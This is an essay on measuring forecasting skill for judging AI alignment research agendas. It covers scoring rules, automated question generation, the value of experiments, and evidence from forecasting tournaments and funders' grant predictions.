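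The score depends on how much computing time the proposer needs to match an expert. Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to get an equally good result. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks.

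Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks do not measure forecasting, because someone could do well by proposing quick experiments and learning from each failure, without correctly predicting any of the results. Everyone is also given the problem to work on, which leaves out the part of research taste closest to choosing an agenda. Finally, the tasks have fast feedback and results that are easy to check, and agenda-level claims have neither.

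### Writing questions automatically

Pairs from old papers will run out, or forecasters will have read them, so a regular test needs new questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes forecasting questions. One agent reads a text (usually a news article), searches the web and suggests up to seven rough questions. Another specifies exactly what would count as a yes or a no. Other agents then reject questions that are vague, too easy or hard to check.

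The system wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499, about one in nine. A few months later, a second group of agents looked up the answers. An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand, and from that sample the team estimates that 96% of the questions were sound and that the agents resolved 95% of them correctly. Other experienced forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

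A 5% error rate in judging outcomes can make it much harder to tell two similar forecasters apart. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of coming true, and the judge reverses 5% of verdicts. The claim will then appear to come true 77% of the time. The average lead of a forecaster who says 80% over one who says 70% falls from 0.01 to 0.004, and the number of claims needed to tell them apart rises from 502 to about 3,470. The effect would be smaller here, because only two of the four errors in the sample were reversed verdicts. The other two were questions that the agents should have voided. With 2% of verdicts reversed, about 910 claims would be enough.

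Bosse and colleagues point out that earlier automatic systems relied on regular data such as weather and share prices, which produced trivial or highly correlated questions. Their system draws on more varied material, and a model that compared random pairs of questions within the same topic rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. But questions about different things can still have linked answers. The set includes 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single breakdown in talks might have determined the answers to many of them. Similarly, a question about detecting deception in one model and a question about detecting harmful requests in another may both depend on whether linear probes work well.

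A simple way to check whether questions are trivial is to see whether better forecasters get better scores. Forecasting 29% on every question, the share that resolved yes, would have earned a Brier score of 0.207. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134, so the scores did reflect ability. An organiser could run the same check on alignment questions before asking busy researchers to answer them.

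A funder could have the system work from the research plans of the projects it supports instead of news articles, and write a question about the main result of each project. The UK's Alignment Project, with its 60 projects, would supply 60 questions in its first round. Because the teams have already committed to the experiments, the answers would depend less on what researchers choose to try. Those choices complicated Casper's predictions about Anthropic's paper. The funder would have to require every team to report its result, including failures, and to keep its members out of the contest on their own project's question.

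### How much one result should change a forecast

Even a perfectly written question may be a poor guide to the agenda. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of success. A planned experiment has a 70% chance of working if the agenda will eventually succeed, and a 50% chance if it won't. The overall chance that it works is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56

If the experiment works, the agenda's chance of success rises to 0.21/0.56, or 37.5%. If it fails, the chance falls to 0.09/0.44, or about 20%. Either way, a funder who thought the agenda was unlikely to succeed should still think so.

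A more general formula shows what would make the experiment more useful. Let s be the agenda's chance of success, u the chance that the experiment works if the agenda will succeed, v the chance that it works if the agenda won't, and m the overall chance that it works. A positive result raises s by s(1 − s)(u − v)/m, and a negative one lowers it by s(1 − s)(u − v)/(1 − m). Squaring these changes, weighting them by how likely they are and dividing by the original uncertainty, s(1 − s), gives

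share of uncertainty removed = s(1 − s)(u − v)²/(m(1 − m))

This is the square of the correlation between the experiment's outcome and the agenda's. It is also the proportion by which learning the result should reduce the expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast about the agenda. The table applies it to four experiments, each with s at 30%.

| Works if agenda will succeed | Works if it won't | Agenda's chance after a positive result | After a negative result | Uncertainty removed |
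|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 70% | 50% | 37.5% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 5% | 68% | 25% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% | 43% |

The gap between u and v matters most, because the formula squares it. An experiment that will work whether or not the agenda is sound has no gap, however impressive the demonstration. For a given gap, an experiment is more informative if its overall chance of working is close to 0% or 100%, as in the third row. That experiment will probably fail, which would barely change the estimated probability that the agenda is sound, but a success would more than double it.

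Evidence from several weak experiments can add up, but slowly. With experiments like the one in the second row, it would take seven positive results in a row to raise the probability that the agenda succeeds from 30% to above 80%. Even if the agenda will succeed, some experiments will fail, so it would typically take about 27 experiments to get there. This assumes that the results are independent given whether the agenda succeeds. If the experiments all use the same technique, it will take more.

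### Learning about the agenda

Funders can use an experiment more directly by letting its result change their view of an agenda, without asking anyone to forecast it. Researchers run experiments anyway, and funders do not need to know whose judgement is best. A well-chosen experiment can also end an argument sooner than years of debate would, especially if both sides say beforehand what result would change their minds.

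The values of u and v are themselves opinions. No agenda has yet aligned a superhuman system, so nobody can look up how often early experiments worked in agendas that later succeeded. People may also disagree about whether a result is encouraging. Betley and colleagues present emergent misalignment as a warning about the side effects of narrow training. Yudkowsky, despite his usual pessimism, thought it might be the best AI news of 2025 up to then, because it suggested that models tie different kinds of good behaviour together. He did not expect this to change the eventual outcome, but he thought it might keep AI systems useful for longer.

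Unreported failures weaken the evidence further. Suppose a team runs up to five independent experiments, each with a 70% chance of working if the agenda will succeed and a 50% chance if it won't, and publishes as soon as one works. The team will have something to publish 99.8% of the time if the agenda will succeed and 96.9% of the time if it won't. A reader who knows this should raise their estimate of the agenda's chance of success only from 30% to 30.6%, while a reader who thinks the team ran one experiment will raise it to 37.5%.

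### Learning about the forecaster

An experiment can be a good test of forecasters even if its result is useless for judging the research agenda. If an experiment is equally likely to work whether or not the agenda succeeds, but one researcher gives it an 80% chance of working and another gives it 50%, the result is still evidence about which of them understands the experiment better. Conversely, an experiment that might determine whether an agenda succeeds won't help identify the better forecasters if everyone gives it a 50% chance of working.

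Questions about experiments are particularly weak at settling disagreements about agendas. Suppose a believer gives an agenda a 60% chance of success and a sceptic gives it 10%. They agree that an experiment has a 70% chance of working if the agenda will succeed (u) and a 50% chance if it will fail (v). The believer should then give the experiment a 62% chance of working and the sceptic 52%. The gap between their forecasts for the experiment is the gap between their forecasts for the agenda multiplied by u − v, so 50 points shrink to 10. If the believer is right about agendas of this kind, showing it with 80% power would take about 740 such experiments, each on a different agenda. If u were 90% and v were 20%, the gap would be 35 points and about 64 experiments would be enough.

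The reasons for testing forecasters on the results of experiments are mostly practical. Everyone can answer the same questions, the results arrive within months, and a few days' work can produce a longer record than most researchers would otherwise build in a lifetime. Knowing which experiments will work is also useful in itself to anyone who runs a laboratory or awards small grants.

The questions can't provide evidence that skill at predicting experiments carries over to judging agendas, and results from the 2022 tournament so far show no sign that short-run accuracy predicts long-run views. Suppose the true correlation between the two skills is 0.3, and a test of 200 questions has a reliability of 0.7. By the attenuation formula, a researcher's test score would have a correlation of 0.3 × √0.7, or 0.25, with true skill at judging agendas. With 800 questions, the reliability would rise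 to about 0.9 but the correlation only to 0.28, and adding more questions could never raise it above 0.3.

If a trained AI model can predict experiments better than most experts, a researcher may have earned a high score by asking the model. An organiser could forbid this, as Jaffe and Sherburn did when their experts designed experiments, but a funder might then wonder why he shouldn't consult the model himself. A human record would still be useful for judgements that nobody can train a model on, such as whether an agenda is worth ten years of work, but the test does not measure those judgements.

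Organisers can learn more from each question by asking for three numbers: the chance that the experiment works, the agenda's chance of success if it does, and the agenda's chance of success if it doesn't. They can score the first within months. The difference between the other two shows how much the researcher thinks the result matters, and the three together let her check her overall forecast for the agenda before anyone runs the experiment. Suppose she gives the experiment a 56% chance of working, and the agenda a 60% chance of success if it works and a 25% chance if it fails. Her current forecast for the agenda should then be 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.25, or about 45%. If she says it is 30%, at least one of her four numbers is wrong.

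## Pooled records and scoring against the crowd

A funder who cannot wait to see whether a researcher's claims about research agendas come true can include the researcher's forecasts on other subjects, combine the records of many people, or compare each forecast with what other people currently predict instead of with the outcome. All of these give her a larger sample, but none measures exactly how accurate the researcher's claims about agendas are.

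### A hundred questions about world politics

The best-known search for skilled forecasters pooled each person's forecasts across many subjects. The US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015 included 481 questions over four seasons, mostly about geopolitics and economics. After each season, the Good Judgment Project ranked its forecasters and invited the top 2% in each experimental group to work together the next season as superforecasters. The project won the tournament. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the win to these teams, along with training against common biases, incentives for careful thinking and better algorithms for combining forecasts.

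A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, and the usual rule of thumb is based on those figures. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%.

A hundred questions cannot separate two similar forecasters, as the simulated contests showed. Selecting the top scorers works with thousands of volunteers because their abilities differ widely, though much of a winner's lead is still luck. If scores follow a normal curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between seasons is weak, about 0.45, so the same people should average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean the next time, near the 86th percentile. They would still be a very good group to consult, but a field of 300 researchers has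 only six people in its top 2%, and an organiser who picked six would probably miss some of the best.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Pooling questions from different subjects brings back the problem that some questions are much easier than others. The simplest remedy is to subtract the average Brier score on a question from each person's score and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.30 on a question where the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Another scores 0.10 on a question where the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The second forecaster has the lower, and so better, Brier score, but did one standard deviation worse than average on her question, while the first did one standard deviation better than average on his.

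Item response models, which testing agencies use to score exams, go further by estimating how much each question reveals. In a common version,

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. Take two people with abilities of 0 and 1. On a very easy question (a = 1, b = −3), their chances of a correct answer are 95% and 98%, so the result says little about which of them is better. On a sharper question with a difficulty between their abilities (a = 2, b = 0.5), the chances are 27% and 73%. For telling these two apart, one question of the second kind is worth about 35 of the first. Forecasts are not simply right or wrong, so the versions for forecasting model a transformed Brier score instead.

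In practice the gain has been small. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that item response scores in the Good Judgment Project were very consistent (reliability 0.89) but correlated at only 0.30 with ordinary accuracy on the same questions. In two seasons of a later government tournament, item response scores predicted accuracy on new questions slightly less well than simple scores did (0.30 against 0.36, and 0.53 against 0.54).

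Both adjustments also need other people to have answered the same questions, and item response models work best when most people have answered most of them. If only the person who made a claim gave a numerical forecast for it, there is no average to compare that forecast with. Most public claims about alignment agendas are like this, so when a researcher gets one right, nobody can tell whether the prediction was bold or easy.

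### Whether the skill carries over to alignment

A funder could ask alignment researchers to forecast elections and oil prices, and have a hundred resolved forecasts within a year. How much this would help depends on how far forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. The closest evidence comes from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. Experts' performance inside their specialty correlated with their performance outside it at 0.31 for discrimination and 0.39 for calibration. Their performance on short-range and long-range forecasts correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.44 for discrimination and 0.53 for calibration, although most of the long-range forecasts covered only three to five years.

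If two scores follow normal curves and have a correlation of r, the person who does better on the first also does better on the second with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation of 0.31 this is 60%, and with 0.44 it is about 65%. Noise in both scores lowers these correlations, so the underlying skills are probably more closely related. Still, a funder who chose between two alignment researchers by their election forecasts should expect to do only modestly better than a coin toss.

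Other signs that funders might rely on are even weaker guides to accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people's ratings of their own expertise were extremely consistent across sets of questions but had no correlation with accuracy. Two medical studies compared forecasters' citation records with their accuracy. One found no relationship, and also found that doctors who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its results no better than outsiders did. The other found a weak relationship. In Tetlock's study, the experts whom journalists and governments consulted most were more overconfident than the rest.

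People's behavior while forecasting was more informative. Those who changed their forecasts often, and by small amounts, tended to be more accurate on other questions too. An alignment funder could check this by asking researchers to update the same forecasts every few months, which few now do.

A test can partly replace the year of forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour assessment that combines real forecasting questions with tasks such as using base rates and revising a probability given new evidence. Scores on the test explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide range of events, a correlation of about 0.87. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as well as established superforecasters. However, a third of the superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile, so a funder who hired only from the top quarter would have rejected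 them.

Like score reliability, the 75% figure would probably be lower among alignment researchers, who are more alike. If the standard deviation of the predictable part of their accuracy were half that of the general test-takers, and the rest stayed the same, the explained share would fall to 43%. That would still be a lot to learn in an hour. But the test measures general forecasting skill, and someone can handle base rates perfectly without knowing whether a proposed method would work on a superhuman model. A low score may be more useful to a funder than a high one, since a person who ignores base rates and misreads new evidence probably wouldn't judge research agendas well.

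### What one funder's staff predicted about its grants

A funder can combine many people's forecasts on one subject instead of one person's forecasts on many. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has done this with predictions about its own grants. Its staff can add forecasts to the document that recommends a grant, such as a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and marked 743 of them as true or false. About half of the 2,850 had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more.

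A prediction of exactly 50% belongs to the 40–50% row in this table of the 743.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Calibration was good overall. The clearest exception is the last row, where three of eight near-certain predictions failed. If each had a 95% chance of coming true, independently of the others, three or more would fail 0.6% of the time. But a result that unlikely would appear in at least one of ten rows about 6% of the time, so the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than the 0.6% figure suggests.

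The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. About half of the predictions came true, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. Discrimination was 0.037, about 15% of the maximum possible, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. With 743 predictions, chance inflates the discrimination figure by only about 0.002, compared with 0.05 in the earlier example of 20 coin tosses. The sample is large enough to say with some confidence that staff were well calibrated but not very good at telling which grants would meet their targets.

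That may reflect effort more than ability, because staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes. A colleague suggested to Prieto that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while discrimination requires research into each case. Prieto was unsure whether better scores would be worth the extra time.

### Predictions without a verdict

By March 2022, 1,345 of the predictions were ready for scoring, but staff had not scored 602 of them (45%). They had looked at 115 of these and left them unscored because the wording was vague, checking would take too long, a condition had not been met or the grant had not gone ahead. The other 487 were overdue, often because staff wait to score a grant's predictions until they consider renewing it. Another 57 predictions could come true but never be proved false, because they had no end date.

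The missing verdicts could change the results considerably. Of the scored predictions, 51% came true. That share would be 28% if all 602 predictions without verdicts had failed, and 73% if they had all come true. Neither extreme is likely, but a much smaller bias would matter too. If the predictions without verdicts had an average Brier score of 0.29, the whole set would score no better than answering 50% to everything.

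The person who made a prediction usually also judged it, as Casper did with his ten forecasts about Anthropic's paper. Prieto warns that staff might unconsciously choose easy events or resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. As on the forecasting websites, the choice of questions may also explain why accuracy did not fall at longer horizons.

The charity evaluator GiveWell had similar trouble. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that 198 of the 660 forecasts its researchers made between 2021 and 2023 had resolved. The researchers were mildly overconfident, as unlikely events happened more often than they forecast and likely ones less often. Forecasts in the 10–20% range, for example, averaged 17%, but the events happened 25% of the time. Some forecasts could not be settled on time because they depended on GiveWell's own later analysis. One gave a 60% chance that a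 water programme's estimated cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but the researchers did not have enough new data by then to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that both its staff and the groups it funds tend to be too optimistic about timelines.

An alignment funder can use this information without knowing anything about individual forecasters. If colleagues' near-certain forecasts often fail, she can discount the next one, and if grantees usually finish late, she can allow more time. But she cannot use the pooled record to decide which colleague to believe. Suppose ten people each make 100 forecasts at 70%, and 85 come true for each of the first five people but only 55 for each of the others. Pooled together, 70% of the forecasts come true, so the group looks perfectly calibrated even though every member is off by 15 points. Prieto notes that calibration varied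 a lot between staff members and suggests that they look at their own curves before making any correction.

The predictions were also mostly about what grantees would do, such as hiring analysts or winning commitments from companies, rather than whether a whole line of work would succeed. One sample prediction gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. This comes closer to judging an agenda, and unlike most public claims it specifies what kind of person would judge the outcome, but the verdict is still another person's opinion.

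More evidence should exist by now, since most of the 1,448 predictions not yet due in March 2022 have since come due. Coefficient Giving announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which paid for outside projects, but its page about the fund describes forecasting as part of the funder's own work.

### How much weight a short record deserves

A funder does not have to choose between a person's own record and the group's. Partial pooling combines them, with a weight that depends on how much evidence the person has supplied:

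weight on a person's own record = t²/(t² + s²/n)

Here t is the standard deviation of people's true average scores, s is the noise in the score for a single claim, and n is the number of settled claims. The rest of the weight goes to the group average. For someone who correctly gives 80% to every claim, s is about 0.24, as calculated earlier. If t is 0.03, the weights are as follows.

| Settled claims | Weight on own record |
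|---|---|
| 8 | 11% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 100 | 61% |

A researcher might accumulate about eight claims in four years, and grant documents at Open Philanthropy contained between three and eight predictions each. Suppose the group averages 0.20 and a researcher with eight claims scores an excellent 0.10. The best estimate of her true average is 0.20 − 0.11 × 0.10, or 0.189. For a colleague who scores 0.17 on a hundred claims, the estimate is 0.20 − 0.61 × 0.03, or 0.182. A funder should therefore expect slightly better forecasts from him, even though her raw score is much better.

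The formula also shows that the funder learns little from eight claims. The funder's uncertainty about a researcher's true average falls from 0.030 to 0.028. If the claims are correlated at 0.3, they carry as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and the weight falls from 11% to about 4%.

Asking everyone the same questions also helps here. A forecaster whose average penalty is 0.03 worse than a perfect forecaster's is typically off by about 17 percentage points. On claims with an 80% chance, the gap between their penalties has noise of about 0.14 per claim. Reducing s from 0.24 to 0.14 raises the weight on eight claims to 27%.

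If all the researchers have the same number of claims, partial pooling moves everyone's score towards the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. It stops a funder from overreacting to a short record, but it is no better than the raw scores for identifying the best forecaster.

She also has to decide which group's average to use. For an interpretability researcher, the group could be interpretability researchers, all alignment researchers or everyone in a public tournament. With eight claims, the group average makes up 89% of the estimate, so an exceptional researcher will look much like the rest of the group for many years.

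### Replacing the outcome with the crowd's forecast

The long wait disappears if the funder doesn't need outcomes at all. In proxy scoring, the forecaster's penalty is her squared distance from the crowd's forecast, c, instead of from the outcome:

proxy score = (p − c)²

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, show when this gives the right incentive. Let q be the true probability. If the crowd's forecast is unbiased, meaning that it equals q on average, then the expected penalty is

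(p − q)² + the variance of c

As with the Brier score, only the first part depends on the forecaster, so she does best to state q.

A crowd's forecast usually varies much less than an outcome, which can only be 0 or 1, so proxy scores are less noisy. In the earlier contest, each claim has an 80% chance of coming true, and one forecaster says 80% while the other says 70%. If the crowd's forecast averages 80% with a standard deviation of five points, the better forecaster's average lead is still 0.01, but the noise per claim drops from 0.08 to 0.01. She needs about eight claims to show that she is better, instead of 502.

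This large reduction in sample size depends on the crowd being unbiased. If the crowd's forecasts average 74%, they are closer to 70% than to 80%, so the worse forecaster, who says 70%, gets the better score. Adding claims only makes this wrong result more certain. After about 200, his lead would probably be statistically significant.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on one season of the Good Judgment Project, using 5,728 forecasts on 98 questions. For the crowd's forecast they did not take the simple average, m, but pushed it away from 50%:

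c = m²/(m² + (1 − m)²)

The adjustment raises an average forecast of 70% to 84%, to correct for each person usually having only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely, and two people each toss it once in private. If both see heads, each should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads. Someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%, so the two people's average of 68% is too cautious. But if both had watched the same toss, 68% would be right.

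The researchers then compared pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. They used up to 30 questions to pick the better forecaster in each pair, then checked the choice against the outcomes of 30 others. With 30 questions, proxy scores picked the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, and Brier scores based on real outcomes did so 82% of the time. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better because outcomes are so noisy. Since chance alone would be right half the time, proxy scores at 30 questions achieved about 72% of the improvement over chance that Brier scores did. Witkowski and colleagues give the figure as 89% because they divide 73% by 82% without subtracting chance.

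Later results are consistent with this. In the Good Judgment Project data that Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed, proxy scores on half of a person's questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on the other half. Past accuracy had a stronger correlation, at 0.74, but proxy scores had the strongest of any measure available before the outcomes were known. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect scores based on the crowd to be the most useful kind in a long-range tournament about existential risk, where accuracy can provide little information at first. They also cite a study of 175 forecasters in which such scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

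### Predicting other people's predictions

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best guess about their median is also her best guess about the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed the method for questions that may never have an answer, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented.

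Their first study tested whether people would forecast as carefully under this rule as when they were scored on outcomes. In it, 1,284 online participants received ten questions about the end of June 2021, on subjects such as Covid cases, share prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that the prizes would be random. The table shows the median error, measured in standard deviations of the control group.

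| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes, and both beat no scoring. But by a rough calculation from the standard errors, scoring on outcomes could really be better than reciprocal scoring by as much as 0.15, which is most of the 0.19 it gained over no scoring. When participants also had to say how high or low the answer might be, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring on outcomes.

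The study shows that promising people a reciprocal score makes them forecast carefully, but not how well the scores identify the best forecaster. This gap is a larger limitation for someone looking for an adviser.

In the second study, which began in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US Covid deaths under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams could not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Karger and colleagues found that later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. That research gave less support to the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

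The teams' forecasts of total deaths show that independent groups can agree and still be wrong. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but deaths had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. A team member who had forecast 350,000 for 2020 would have been much closer to the truth than the median, but reciprocal scoring would have reduced her bonus.

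Organisers can also score forecasters against a mix of outcomes and crowd forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that proxy scores on a person's current questions helped them predict accuracy even when they already knew how the person had done on dozens of other questions. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, propose full accuracy scoring as a way to find good forecasters sooner. The simplest mixed score would use the outcome for each settled claim and the crowd's forecast for each open one. For a researcher with two settled claims and 18 open ones, this score would measure only agreement with the crowd on 90% of the claims.

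### The dissenter who is right

The main objection to scoring against the crowd is that it penalises a person for disagreeing, even when she is right. Suppose most researchers give an agenda a 40% chance of meeting its target, and one gives it 10%. If 10% is correct, her proxy score is 0.09, while a colleague who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Scored on outcomes, her expected Brier score is 0.09 and his is 0.18. Crowd-based scoring therefore ranks them in the wrong order, and will do so on every claim where the crowd makes the same mistake.

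Something like this would have happened in the 2022 existential risk tournament. Superforecasters gave the actual result on the MATH test an average probability of 9.3%. A forecaster who gave it 60% would have had a penalty of 0.26 when scored against that average. Scored against the actual result, the same forecaster would have had a penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.82 for someone who had copied the average.

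The usual reply is that crowds are more accurate than most of their members, as the median forecast was in that tournament, so most dissenters are wrong. This is a good reply when people's errors are independent. If each of 25 people is typically 15 points off, their average is typically three points off, and another equally skilled person has a 13% chance of being closer to the truth.

Shared errors weaken it, because averaging cannot remove them. The table assumes normally distributed errors and a crowd of 25.

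| Correlation between people's errors | Crowd's typical error | Chance that one more person is closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | 13% |
| 0.5 | 11 points | 36% |
| 0.8 | 13 points | 43% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the crowd is only slightly better than a random member of the field, so a funder who dismissed every dissenter would be wrong nearly half the time.

Karger and colleagues anticipate two forms of the objection. First, a forecaster may expect her peers to be biased and copy their bias. The researchers answer that this is a poor strategy when the peers have strong records, since such people are usually well calibrated. Second, she may know something the other group does not. They answer that large teams address this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%, so she can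 safely use it in her forecast.

Both answers are weaker in alignment. Nobody has a strong record of forecasting agendas, so an organiser would have to choose the panel by reputation or by skill on other subjects. Teams would also be small. If each of eight people on the other team has a 90% chance of missing the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the information is an unpublished result inside one company, the other team may have no way to find it.

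A forecaster with private information then has a reason to hide it. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, she cares about being right with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, so her best forecast is

(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to say)/(α + π)

In the model, a forecaster's own estimate is the same as the one she expects from the others, because she has no reason to think that they have seen different evidence. A dissenter knows that the two differ. If she believes 10%, expects the others to say 40% and cares equally about both goals, she should say 25%. After the second study, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average they put the difference at only about 15%.

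### Choosing a crowd in a small field

Alignment researchers read the same papers and often share assumptions about how fast AI will improve, so their errors are probably far from independent. The adjustment that pushes the average away from 50% could then make it less accurate. In the coin example, two people who had watched the same toss would both correctly say 68%. The formula that Witkowski and colleagues used would turn this into 82%, and anyone who correctly said 68% would get a worse score for seeming too cautious.

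Outsiders' errors would be more independent, but outsiders know less about the subject, and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Specialists know more, but those who chose to work on an agenda probably think better of it than people who left or never joined, so a proxy score from interpretability researchers would tend to favour optimists about interpretability. An organiser could include equal numbers of supporters and sceptics, but the score would then favour forecasters whose views fell halfway between the two groups.

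When an organiser scores forecasters against the crowd average, leaving out each person's own forecast matters more in a small group. It made little difference among hundreds of Good Judgment Project members, but in a panel of eight, each person's forecast makes up an eighth of the average.

Some methods treat dissenters better. Surrogate scoring assumes that the crowd is biased and tries to estimate and correct the bias. Contribution scoring measures how much less accurate the crowd would have been without a particular person. Suppose 19 people say 40%, one says 10% and the event does not happen. Without the dissenter, the crowd's Brier score would have been 0.012 worse, so she gets credit. Without any one of the others, the score would have been very slightly better. The organiser can't calculate this until the outcome is known, so contribution scoring doesn't shorten the wait.

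The most promising variant for a field divided into camps may be one that Karger and colleagues describe from a study of American views on China. The study's designers identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. An alignment funder could ask researchers to predict the median forecasts of interpretability's supporters and of its critics, then survey both groups and score the predictions within a week. Disagreeing with both groups would not lower a researcher's score as long as she understood what they thought. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, though, people who understood each other's arguments well still disagreed sharply about the risk.
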